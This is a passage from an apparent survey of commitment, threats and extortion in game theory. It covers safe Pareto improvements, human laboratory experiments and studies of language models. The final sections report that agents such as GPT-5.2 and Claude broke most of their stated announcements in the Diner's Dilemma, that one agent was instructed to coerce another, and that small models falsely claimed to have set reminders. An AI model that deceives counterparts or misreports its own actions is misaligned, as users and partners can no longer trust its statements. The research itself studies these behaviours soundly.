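An outsider may also want to know which of two games is better for the players. For example, a friend of Alice and Bob might be able to choose which version of Chicken they play. The usual approach is to predict which equilibrium they would reach in each version. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) call that "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem" and ask how much one can infer without solving it.

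Their example has three versions of Chicken. The first contains a dominated action, and the second is the same game without it. The third has the same structure as the second, but each payoff *x* becomes 2*x* + 4, which is higher whenever *x* is above −4. If Alice and Bob play the first game like the second, and the second like the third, then they play the first like the third. Every outcome in the third is better for both of them than its counterpart in the first, so their friend should choose the third.

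Inferences like this chain statements of the form "if the players would reach this outcome in one game, they would reach one of these outcomes in another". One can also reverse a statement or combine two statements about the same pair of games. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, for arbitrary starting assumptions, one cannot always derive every valid conclusion with these rules. They also proved that deciding whether a conclusion follows is co-NP-complete in general, so no fast method is likely to solve every case.

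The rules do find every valid conclusion, in polynomial time, under the more natural assumptions in the paper. These include the two assumptions of the 2021 model. Another applies to some games where the players want to coordinate and one way of doing so is better for both but riskier. It assumes that players who would have chosen the better action will still choose it after a payoff change that makes it more attractive to each of them and the safer action less so. The polynomial-time result is for a given list of games, and finding an improvement can still be hard when the number of possible games is enormous, as it is when principals can give their representatives any goals they like.

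### How often random games allow an improvement

To compare the methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games for each size from three to nine actions per player, drawing each payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For each game and method, they removed the dominated actions, checked whether a safe improvement existed and, if so, found the one with the largest average gain in the players' combined payoff. They calculated the averages as if all the remaining outcomes were equally likely.

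| Commitments available | Games with an improvement | Average gain in combined payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Changed goals for representatives | 6.4 per cent | 0.042 |
| Changed goals and payments | 12.1 per cent | 0.053 |
| One agreed outcome or lottery | 7.5 per cent | 0.044 |
| One agreed outcome or lottery, with payments | 10.1 per cent | 0.050 |
| Token game | 9.0 per cent | 0.046 |
| Token game and burning money | 10.6 per cent | 0.049 |
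| Token game and payments | 46.3 per cent | 0.151 |

Token games with payments did far better than anything else, partly because they don't need a dominated action. But about 71 per cent of their improvements could benefit only one player. Both players could gain in about 13 per cent of the games, compared with 8 per cent for token games alone. Drawing the payoffs from a bell curve gave similar results. When the computer also removed actions that are worse than some mixture of others, the share of games with an improvement rose to 13.5 per cent for token games and 51.6 per cent for token games with payments.

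These figures don't estimate how many real conflicts allow a safe improvement. When payoffs are random, two outcomes almost never have the same total payoff, so a single outcome has the highest total. In a dispute over a fixed prize, every peaceful division may have the same total, and only fighting reduces it. Symmetric Chicken, the desert dispute and the threat game are all like this, and payments between the players can't improve any of them. The simulations also assume that payments cost nothing, and they don't test whether anyone would play a token game as they would have played the original. The average gains aren't forecasts either, because they treat every outcome as equally likely, and a war that both sides work hard to avoid is less likely than that.

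### Agreeing on an improvement

In Chicken with Concede, the drivers might disagree about which safe improvement to use, because a different token game would add 1 to every payoff. A driver who is sure of daring alone would prefer this game, which gives 6 instead of the original token game's 5. A driver who fears that both will dare would prefer the original token game, which raises the payoff for that outcome from −9 to −2, while the other raises it only to −8.

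Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured such disagreements in their random games, looking at those in which both players could gain but had different favourites. With token games and payments, a player who accepted the other's favourite got on average only about 9 per cent of the largest gain it could have had, while each got about 62 per cent if they chose the Nash bargaining solution. With changed goals for representatives, the figures were 46 and 82 per cent, and the players' favourites differed in only about 0.2 per cent of all games.

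Renegotiation is a partial solution. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé apply it to program games in which each player submits whichever program has the highest expected payoff, given its beliefs about the other's. These beliefs can be wrong, so the players may make incompatible demands. Each can add a renegotiation step to the program it would otherwise have used, its default:

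1. If the other program can't renegotiate, play the default.
2. Otherwise, work out what would happen if both played their defaults.
3. If both programs name the same outcome as an improvement on that result, play it. If they don't, play the default.

For example, two AI assistants have to choose one of three times for a meeting. The first time is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different times, nobody meets and both principals get 0. Each assistant may insist on its own principal's favourite because it expects the other to give way. With renegotiation, they can still fall back on the third time.

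A player that maximises expected payoff has little reason to leave out the renegotiation step. It can keep its full demand as its default, so it loses nothing if the other side gives way. If the other program won't renegotiate, or names a different improvement, the player gets its default payoff. If both programs name the same improvement, the player does at least as well as it would under its default. This argument assumes the player is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. It shows only that renegotiating is never worse in expectation, so to conclude that the player will renegotiate, we must also assume that it does so when indifferent.

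The two programs still have to name the same improvement. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé therefore let each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an efficient point from the overlap. They proved that each player then has no reason to refuse certain modest improvements, and that if both accept them, each gets at least the worst payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome. This guarantee is 1 each in both the meeting example and ordinary Chicken, so two drivers who would have crashed get 1 each instead of −9. In a dispute over a pie where giving everything to one side would be efficient, the guarantee is 0, no better than having no agreement.

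This result also requires the first player to believe that the other player won't respond to the added outcomes by withdrawing ones the first player likes better. That is plausible for the modest improvements, because they offer the other player nothing beyond its guaranteed minimum. A more generous offer could give the other player a reason to hold out for it. Further rounds of renegotiation don't necessarily raise the guarantee. If each player expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round, both make tiny concessions until then and end up barely above the minimum.

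The theorems compare a program with the same program plus renegotiation, and they leave out any effect of renegotiation on the defaults. In Chicken, this effect could be large. If both drivers expect a crash to turn into 1 each, then daring against a driver who dares is no worse than swerving, and daring against one who swerves still earns 5 instead of 3. Both may then always dare and get 1, instead of the 2.67 they would average in the mixed equilibrium without renegotiation. The token game avoids this by keeping the crash just as bad in proportion to the other outcomes. In the threat game, the guarantee replaces a carried-out threat, worth −2 to the threatener and −10 to the target, with an outcome worth 0 and −5. A threatener that counts on this risks nothing by making a threat, so a target that refuses 80 per cent of the time would no longer deter it.

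## Laboratory experiments with people

Most of the results so far assume that players care only about the payoffs in the table and respond to commitments accordingly. Experimenters can test this assumption by having volunteers play similar games for real money.

### Commitments seen through noise

Bagwell predicted that a leader would lose its advantage if the follower might misread its action, while van Damme and Hurkens predicted that a mixed equilibrium would preserve it. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the two predictions in Berlin on 142 participants, most of them economics undergraduates. They used the first worked game from the theory of leaders and followers, with the actions renamed and the leader's payoffs multiplied by 1.6. Payoffs are in German marks, listed as (leader, follower).

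| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | (3.20, 4.80) | (6.40, 3.20) |
| Leader plays Down | (1.60, 0.80) | (4.80, 2.40) |

A leader does best by playing Down if the follower can see the leader's action. In the noisy versions, each leader wrote down a choice, put it in an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true action or the opposite one on the outside, and the follower responded before opening the envelope. Participants met a new opponent every round.

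| Chance of a false report | Leaders who played Down in the first round | In the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1 per cent | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10 per cent, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10 per cent, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Followers who read "Down" played Left in only 16 of 212 cases, although in Bagwell's equilibrium followers play Left whatever they read and no leader plays Down. Followers mostly treated the report as true, and leaders learned that they could rely on this. Noise of 10 per cent discouraged many leaders from playing Down at first, so Bagwell's result may describe beginners better than experienced players. The published version of *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports four variants of the game and also finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

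Play in the final rounds is close to the mixed equilibrium, in which leaders play Down 99 or 90 per cent of the time. But followers saw "Up" so rarely that Huck and Müller could hardly test whether they randomised in response, as the equilibrium requires. Each row of the table also comes from a single session whose members learned from one another, so the evidence is weaker than the same number of independent decisions would provide.

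### Reputation

In Kreps and Wilson's account of the chain-store game, an ordinary chain fights early competitors so that later ones will suspect it always fights. Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, had each monopolist face a series of entrants over eight periods. Some versions included "strong" monopolists, whose payoffs made fighting the best response to any entry. "Weak" monopolists, who would have earned more in a single period by sharing the market, often fought all the early entrants, even in versions with no strong monopolists.

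Entrants may already have suspected that the incumbent would fight, since some people fight out of spite. With Selten's payoffs, the first of eight competitors would stay out if it saw a chance of just over 1 in 256 that the incumbent preferred to fight. However, Jung and colleagues found that several of the model's predictions failed, so people seem to build reputations without following the model's equilibrium.

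Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) accept that weak monopolists fought in the early periods, but they think the design gave players too few options to show much about real markets. In later pricing experiments, Edlin, Roux and colleagues (*Hunting Unicorns*, 2019) found that the prospect of price cuts after entry discouraged entrants and let the incumbent charge monopoly prices. The reduced prices were still above cost, so an incumbent might have wanted to make the cuts anyway, which would make the prospect of cuts closer to a warning than a threat.

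### Delegates and binding demands

In the ultimatum game, the proposer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to split a sum of money. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but a survey by Güth and Kocher (2013) reports that offers average 40 to 50 per cent of the sum and that responders are very likely to reject offers of 20 per cent or less. Responders therefore have some bargaining power even if they can't commit to rejecting low offers.

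In *Strategic delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) let players appoint a delegate to play for them. According to Chlaß and Miettinen's summary, responders gained from delegating when the proposer could see the delegate's incentives. When the proposer couldn't see the delegation, responders lost from delegating, because proposers expected the delegate to accept tougher offers. This fits the theory that a commitment helps only if the other side can see it.

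Proposers also got more by using a delegate, although Fershtman and Gneezy point out that the delegate did not serve as a commitment device for them. Perhaps responders were reluctant to reject an offer when that would also hurt the delegate. A gain from delegation isn't by itself evidence that commitment works.

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) tested binding demands with 288 students in Jena. As in their theoretical game, pairs divided 12 euros, and the proposer got 2 euros if they failed to agree. A third of the participants played the ordinary ultimatum game, a third played a version in which the responder could first bind herself to a minimum share, and a third played a version in which both players could do so at the same time. Everyone played 16 rounds, each against a new opponent.

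A self-interested responder should bind herself to demand 10. Nobody did, and the average demand in the two commitment games was about 6.4. Even so, by the last rounds responders were earning about 6 euros with commitment and about 3.6 without. Proposers ended up with roughly 6 in all three games, so the responders' gain came mostly from deals that would otherwise have failed. (The paper's conclusion puts responders ahead of proposers when only responders could commit, but its own test finds no difference.)

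When both could commit, the proposer had nothing to gain by doing so, yet most proposers committed anyway. By the end, almost everyone on both sides demanded 5 or 6. Few pairs failed to agree, fewer than models of incompatible demands would suggest. These pairs knew exactly how much they were dividing, so an even split was an obvious point to agree on. Two sides with different ideas of fairness, like the AI systems in Kokotajlo's example, would not have such an obvious point to agree on.

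Chlaß and Miettinen also describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and co-authors in which responders chose how much it would cost them to back down. Responders often chose a cost too low to hold them to their demand, although proposers conceded more to those who chose a high cost.

### Press and Dyson's extortion strategies

In a repeated game, a player can extort an opponent without announcing anything, by sticking to a rule. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that some rules for the repeated prisoner's dilemma hold a player's surplus at a fixed multiple of its opponent's, whatever the opponent does. A player's surplus is its average payoff minus the payoff from mutual defection. These rules depend only on what happened in the previous round.

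With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier (3 each, 1 each, or 5 and 0), this rule makes the extortioner's surplus three times the opponent's:

| What happened last round | Extortioner's surplus minus three times the opponent's | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 | 9/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 | 0 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 4 − 3 × (−1) = 7 | 7/13 |
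| Both defected | 0 − 3 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

To see why it works, we can count the extortioner's last move as 1 if it cooperated and 0 if it defected, and subtract this from its chance of cooperating next. The differences are −4/13, −13/13, 7/13 and 0, which are the numbers in the middle column divided by 13. Over a long game these differences must average zero, because the chance of cooperating can't keep rising or falling. The middle column therefore averages zero too, so the extortioner's surplus is three times the opponent's.

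An opponent that always cooperates gets about 1.91 per round, while the extortioner gets about 3.73. If the opponent always defects, both get 1. Full cooperation is therefore the opponent's best response, and it also gives the extortioner the most. Whether this counts as exploitation depends on the baseline, since 1.91 is more than the payoff from mutual defection but less than the 3 each player would get from mutual cooperation.

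### Do people give in to extortion?

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 first-year biology students each played 60 rounds against a computer program. The students weren't told what they were playing against or how long the game would last. Each point was worth 10 euro cents, according to a later reanalysis in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*.

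One program used the rule above, and a milder one kept its surplus at one and a half times the student's. Two "generous" programs took the larger share of any shortfall from the mutual cooperation payoff. One program's shortfall was three times the student's, and the other's was one and a half times. Against all four programs, students would have earned most by always cooperating.

Both extortioners earned more than the students they faced, but less than the generous programs did. The strong extortioner averaged 19.2 cents per round and the strongly generous program 23.7. Students cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds against extortioners and in 68 per cent against generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous program.

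Students who resisted the strong extortioner lost money, but they cost the extortioner far more. Students facing it earned about 13 cents per round, when full cooperation would have earned them about 19 and the extortioner about 37. Hilbe and colleagues calculated that cooperating 10 percentage points less often cost a student 1.1 cents per round and the strong extortioner 2.9 cents.

The researchers think a wish for fair outcomes was an important reason, and more than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. Slow learning may also have contributed. The extortioners started by defecting and never cooperated after mutual defection, so a student had to cooperate alone, at a loss, to find out that cooperation was profitable. The generous programs cooperated from the start.

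Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, got the opposite result when people played for much longer and knew that their opponent was a computer. A longer game gives people more time to learn that cooperating earns them more, and people who know they are playing a program have less reason to hope that resistance will change its behavior. The two experiments differ in both respects, so comparing them doesn't show which mattered more. Either way, extortion seems to work better when the other player can tell that the extortioner won't change, as one would expect if the strategy works like a commitment.

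People also try to extort one another. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021), they succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts destroyed cooperation. Power over others also helps people extort. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one member of each group could have another member replaced. Of 29 players with this power, 13 became extortioners. They averaged 27.1 cents per round and their partners 16.1, while the other 16 players with this power averaged 22.1. Because players chose whether to extort, some of the difference in their earnings may be due to the partners they happened to have.

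Outside rewards can keep extortion going even when it loses money in the game. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortioners came out ahead only because of a 10-euro bonus. Their partners resisted at a cost to themselves, but the extortioners didn't become more cooperative. People may also choose extortioners to represent them. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports that voters favoured representatives who pushed other groups to contribute while contributing less themselves.

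### Anger as a source of credibility

The students who resisted extortion had made no binding commitment to do so. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) propose in a draft paper, *Credible Threats*, that anger can partly take the place of commitment, and that making a threat helps to produce the anger.

In one game, the first player can share, which gives her $7 and the second player $13, or grab. If she grabs, he can accept, which gives her $17 and him $3, or punish her, which leaves both with nothing. Backward induction predicts that he will accept, so any threat to punish is empty.

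In their theory, a player's frustration is the payoff he expected minus the best he can still get. Each dollar the other player receives lowers his utility by his frustration times θ, which measures how prone he is to anger. If he expected her to share, his frustration after a grab is 13 − 3 = 10. Accepting is then worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17 to him, where 17 is her payoff, and punishing is worth 0, so he punishes if θ is above 3/170, or about 0.018. If he expected her to grab, he isn't frustrated and takes the $3. Making a threat can change what he expects. If he thinks she believes his threat, he expects her to share, and he will be angry enough to punish her if she doesn't.

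Dufwenberg and colleagues tested this with 294 participants at Virginia Tech, who played 20 rounds with changing partners. The games varied what the second player got by accepting, from $1 to $5. In half the sessions the second player could send a short message, and 54 per cent of the messages contained threats. First players shared 58 per cent of the time when messages were possible and 41 per cent when they weren't. In the simple version of the game, the results by type of message were:

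| Message from the second player | First player shared | Second player punished after a grab |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 66 per cent | 43 per cent |
| Anything else | 46 per cent | 18 per cent |

People who were readier to punish also sent more threats, which weakens the difference in punishment as evidence. Comparing randomly assigned sessions avoids this problem, and in those sessions second players punished 30 per cent of grabs with or without messages. But this comparison is also flawed, because messages changed which second players faced a grab. Participants' stated expectations and plans support the theory better. Threats raised both sides' expectations that the other would act accordingly, while other messages did not.

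First players seem to have overestimated how likely they were to be punished. In the simple version with messages, they put the chance at 60 per cent on average, while second players planned to punish 45 per cent of the time. Without messages, the figures were 41 and 38 per cent. A first player who cares only about money should share if she thinks the chance of punishment is above a threshold, which ranges from 53 to 67 per cent depending on the game. Second players followed through on only 43 per cent of ignored threats, so many of the threats that worked would probably have failed if first players had known the true odds.

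### Small stakes and student participants

Because experimenters assign people to treatments at random, even small student samples can show that a commitment or a message changes behaviour. They can also show that an exact prediction fails, as when none of the responders in Jena demanded 10 euros. But these samples are poor evidence of how often a government or a criminal gang would carry out a threat.

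The amounts at risk were small. Students who resisted the strong extortioner gave up about 4 euros each over an hour. The cost of punishing clearly matters even within this range. In Dufwenberg and colleagues' simple game without messages, second players punished 65 per cent of grabs when accepting would have brought them $1, but only 8 per cent when it would have brought them $5. Costly threats might therefore lose their credibility in serious conflicts, but the anger theory implies the opposite if all payoffs grow in proportion. When payoffs are ten times as large, punishing costs ten times as much, but frustration and the other player's gain each grow tenfold too, so the required θ falls from about 0.018 to 0.0018. The players always had $20 to divide, so the experiment can't show which view is right.

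Several of these results emerged only after participants had played many rounds. Parties to a real dispute may get only one attempt, so the first rounds may be the better guide. Most leaders in Berlin who faced 10 per cent noise didn't try to commit in their first round.

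## Experiments with language models

A threat gives a rational target a reason to comply only if carrying it out would hurt the target. In preliminary tests, Oesterheld and colleagues found that even strong language models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to harmful ones. One pointless threat was to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas unless the target suspended a campaign.

They suspect this comes from the models' training text, which probably contains very few pointless threats. If a character in a story demands $100 and threatens to bake nine very salty loaves of bread otherwise, the other character probably has some reason to mind, so a model that has learned to continue such stories will predict that he pays.

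Some models seemed inclined to refuse every threat. Giving a surrogate goal to a model that always refuses is trivial, so Oesterheld and colleagues wrote detailed instructions to get more varied behaviour. These told the model to maximise its user's expected utility, ignore threats that could not hurt the user, and give in to severe and credible ones. Their main results are therefore weak evidence of how models respond to threats without these instructions.

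### Giving a model a surrogate goal

Oesterheld and colleagues wanted a model to respond to threats against a surrogate goal exactly as it would respond to threats against its user's real interests. The surrogate goal was to prevent threateners from burning their own money. The researchers had GPT-4 draft 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its online directory. Each scenario came with three versions of the threat:

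- The real threat would harm the user. Here, the company would spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, at a stated cost to itself.
- The surrogate threat was to burn the same amount of the company's own money.
- The pointless threat was to do something irrelevant to both the user and the surrogate goal.

The model could only give in or refuse. The researchers collected 20 responses to each threat and compared how often the model gave in. They tried four methods:

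1. **Prompt.** One set of instructions explains surrogate goals, asks the model to adopt this one, and gives examples of how to tell surrogate threats, real threats and texts without a threat apart.
2. **Fine-tuning.** The researchers collected responses to real threats and trained the model to give the same responses to the matching surrogate threats. They used 69 scenarios for training and the other 32 for testing.
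3. **Three separate steps.** The model first decides whether a text contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model rewrites it as the corresponding real threat. It then responds to the rewritten text.
4. **Three steps with a tuned translator.** This works like the third method, but the model that rewrites the threats has had extra training on 71 of the scenarios.

In the last two methods, each step takes place in a fresh conversation. If the first two steps work perfectly, the model that chooses the response in the third step isn't told that the original threat was about burning money. That information might lead it to refuse more often, since burned money does its user no harm.

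Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of how often a model gives in. If a model gave in to each kind of threat half the time, chance alone would make the squared difference between the two observed rates average 0.025, which is the square of a gap of about 16 percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues subtracted an estimate of this noise, which is why some of their estimated squared differences are negative.

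Across the models, fine-tuning gave the closest match between responses to surrogate and real threats, the three-step method was nearly as close, and the simple prompt did much worse. With GPT-3.5, though, the three-step method produced usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios, because the model refused to rewrite many of the threats. Fine-tuning worked better with the model's own responses than with responses from the more capable GPT-4.

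A surrogate goal should also leave the rest of a model's behaviour unchanged. Fine-tuning and the three-step method hardly changed how models responded to real threats and didn't make them more likely to give in to pointless ones. The simple prompt did change responses to real threats, and its effect on pointless ones varied by model.

The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which someone might burn money without threatening anyone, such as an artist burning banknotes to protest capitalism. An agent that wasted its user's resources on stopping the artist would be taking the surrogate goal too literally. The three-step method changed the models' chance of acting to save the money by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 points when the model could reason in writing first, and by more than 10 when it could not. For fine-tuned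 models that also received the prompt, the change was about 9 points.

Fine-tuning and the three-step method made little or no difference to scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus score much worse, apparently because the model refused more questions, but did not lower GPT-4's scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall because it matches responses nearly as well as fine-tuning and has the fewest side effects.

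The paper dates from April 2026, but the models it names are from 2023 and 2024. Newer models may follow the simple prompt better, or may be more likely to notice that burned money hurts nobody, but the experiment can't show which.

The measure of success, a squared difference, is also the same whether the model gives in to threats against the surrogate too often or too rarely. The direction matters because a threatener with no other reason to prefer either threat will choose the one that works more often. Giving in slightly too rarely to surrogate threats can therefore undo the protection, while giving in slightly too often helps to attract threats to the surrogate.

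The scenarios also made it easy to match surrogate threats with real ones. Outside the experiment, a business facing hostile advertisements might respond with advertisements of its own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burned money would be. A real threat may also involve a third party whom the surrogate threat doesn't affect. For such cases, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from the model with each kind of threat. That would require agents that choose their own threats, whereas this experiment used scripted ones.

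Researchers have only begun to study agents that threaten each other. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) knew of no earlier study devoted to coercion between AI agents, although they cite work by Karbing and co-authors on how language models reason about threats and offers. In their paper, *Inter-Agent Influence*, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. An agent instructed to coerce the other got its preferred slot in just over half of the runs, but up to 45 per cent of runs ended with no meeting.

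### Announcements that nobody has to keep

An agent can say what it will do without binding itself. Economists call such messages cheap talk, because sending them doesn't lower the sender's payoff and the sender can still do something else. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how three models use these messages: GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, all released between April 2025 and February 2026.

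Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan. The agents then announced their intended actions one after another, and each chose an action after hearing all the announcements. Afterwards, they saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted one another.

In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. Each gets a payoff of 3 if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one. Switching to the expensive meal always raises a diner's own payoff by 3.8 and lowers each other diner's payoff by 1.2. If only one diner orders the cheap meal, that diner therefore gets −1.8.

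When all five agents were GPT-5.2, they broke 96.7 per cent of their announcements. They announced the cheap meal but ordered the expensive one, and each got a payoff of 2. Agents in an all-Llama group broke 98.4 per cent, but they announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one, and each got 2.99. A high rate of broken announcements therefore doesn't by itself show that any agent is exploiting another.

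No model was honest or dishonest in every game. Claude always did what it had announced in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so an agent gains little by misleading the others. But in a game where one agent has to give up some of its reward or everybody loses, it broke 61.9 per cent of its announcements.

In the groups that broke the most announcements, agents had already described the deviation in their private plans more than 90 per cent of the time. Shi and colleagues caution that such a plan is also text generated by the model and may not reflect how it reached its decision. The instructions also required agents to state separately in the plan what they would do and what they would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

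Mixing the models produced clear winners and losers in the Diner's Dilemma. In the groups below, the lone agent announced first.

| Group | Lone agent's average | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| One Llama and four GPT-5.2 agents | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama and four Claude agents | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| One Claude and four GPT-5.2 agents | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The first two rows are consistent with the other four always ordering the expensive meal and Llama ordering the cheap one in about 31 per cent of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52 per cent with Claude. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

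Shi and colleagues think that Llama treated the others' announcements as binding, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated them as cheap talk. Llama did even worse when it announced after all the others, which supports this explanation. Its average fell to 0.23 with GPT-5.2 and to −0.10 with Claude. But among its own copies, Llama ordered the cheap meal after the others had announced the expensive one, so it wasn't simply matching their announcements. It may have learned from earlier rounds that those announcements were false, though it had the same chance to learn this about GPT-5.2 and Claude.

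If the explanation is right, an agent that believes cheap talk gives the speaker more than a leader's advantage. A leader has to carry out its commitment, but a speaker can benefit from being believed and then break its word. The gaps were much smaller in the other five games, where a player who breaks an announcement gains less at the expense of one who cooperates.

The group of Claude and GPT-5.2 agents became honest but not cooperative. In the first round, both models announced the cheap meal about 90 per cent of the time and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth, they announced the expensive meal they were going to order. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, but they still ordered the expensive meal every time and received a payoff of 2.

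### Contracts written into the prompt

A binding contract should remove the doubt that cheap talk leaves. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,535 short stories about risks from AI, each built around one of six simple games. In one story, a defence minister chooses between limiting autonomous weapons and deploying them quickly, while a rival faces the same choice. Two copies of the same model made the decisions.

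The researchers then added descriptions of various remedies to the stories and tried these on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, all from 2025. Without a remedy, the models reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff 62 per cent of the time. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised this rate by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3.

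In the stories based on Chicken, crashes rose from 6 per cent to 38 per cent with contracts, and to 26 per cent when the two sides could exchange non-binding messages. Cobben and colleagues report that models often went straight when told that the other party would swerve.

Going straight is the best response to a driver who is certain to swerve. If only one driver had been bound, the other could have gone straight safely. But the contract existed only as a description in the prompt, so both copies were free to break it, and if each expected it to make the other swerve, both went straight. A mechanism that forced both drivers to swerve would have prevented every crash. The experiment therefore shows what models do when they believe that only the other side is bound, and it is poor evidence about contracts that are enforced.

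The presentation of a game also made a large difference. In stories based on the prisoner's dilemma, an average of 47 per cent of decisions across 15 models led to the cooperative outcome, with 98 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. When the researchers removed the story and left only the payoffs, models defected about 91 per cent of the time on average. Adding numerical payoffs to the full stories also made most models more self-interested. Results from games that state their payoffs openly, like the Diner's Dilemma above, may therefore overstate how often the same models would break their word in an ordinary business negotiation.

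### Promises an agent cannot carry out

Some promises fail even though the speaker has no reason to break them. A chatbot that says "I will remind you tomorrow" normally stops running when it finishes its reply and can do nothing until the user writes again. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call this an empty commitment. In the terms used here, it isn't a commitment, because nothing makes the later action more likely. A threat from the same chatbot to do something tomorrow would be empty for the same reason.

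Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder, a callback or a summary the next morning. They tested four fairly small models that anyone can download: Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B. The oldest, Llama 3.1, dates from 2024. With no tools and no information about when they would run, the models failed in 45.9 per cent of responses. They promised something impossible in 37.2 per cent of responses and falsely claimed to have done something, such as setting a reminder, in 8.7 per cent.

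GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable model from 2026, failed in 4.4 per cent of cases. It usually explained that it could not do what the user wanted. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-6.1 Sol also graded all the responses, including its own.

Tang and colleagues compared the automatic checker's grades with human judgements and found that the checker tended to count too many failures. Even if every disagreement was a false alarm, the four smaller models would have failed at least 31.5 per cent of the time. The failure rate also depends on what users ask. More than half of the requests came from the researchers' own templates, partly because they found hardly any suitable requests in records of real chatbot conversations. The models failed on about 26 per cent of requests adapted from voice-assistant commands and 82 per cent of requests to remember something for a later conversation.

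A scheduling tool lets a model keep some of these promises. Once the model sets a reminder, the scheduler will act the next day whatever the model would say by then. With a scheduler, the smaller models' failure rate dropped to 14.8 per cent. Some failures remained because a model promised a reminder without setting one. This happened with 7.6 per cent of the promises that needed the tool, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details.

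The researchers tried three remedies. The first was a plain description of when the model would run and what it could remember. The second added strict rules, such as never promising a later action without scheduling it. The third was a check on each finished reply, after which the model rewrote any that failed. The table gives changes in percentage points for the four smaller models.

| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Refusals of feasible requests, with a scheduler |
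|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about when it runs | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Strict rules | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Checking and rewriting | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

None of these remedies reliably got the models to use the scheduler. They worked mostly by replacing a false promise with an honest refusal or explanation. That protects the user from relying on the promise, but the user still gets no reminder.

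### Reading and writing programs

In a program game, an agent commits itself by submitting code that the other side can read. The theory assumes that the other side also understands the code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tests this assumption on models from 2024 and 2025, using 239 programs that people wrote for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

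The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6 per cent of the time. Models that answered immediately often did poorly, and a few scored below the 50 per cent expected by chance. Written reasoning helped a great deal, raising Mistral Small's score, for example, from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

The researchers tested whether the models relied on telltale words, as many programs in an early tournament did, by removing the comments and replacing the programs' descriptive names with neutral ones. This made almost no difference, and o4-mini scored 88.0 per cent. It still scored 84.2 per cent when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

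A commitment to refuse threats would keep much of its value even if the threatener read the target's program correctly only 88 per cent of the time. Suppose the threatener in the threat game misreads the program 12 per cent of the time and makes a binding threat whenever it expects the target to give in. A target whose program always refuses would face a threat 12 per cent of the time and lose 1.2 on average, while one whose program gives in would face a threat 88 per cent of the time and lose 4.4 on average.

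Real encounters could be harder than the test. The models had to predict only how a program would treat an unconditional cooperator, but in a program game they would need to know how it responds to their own program. The people who wrote the test programs also had no reason to make their code misleading to a language model, but an opponent in a program game might have one.

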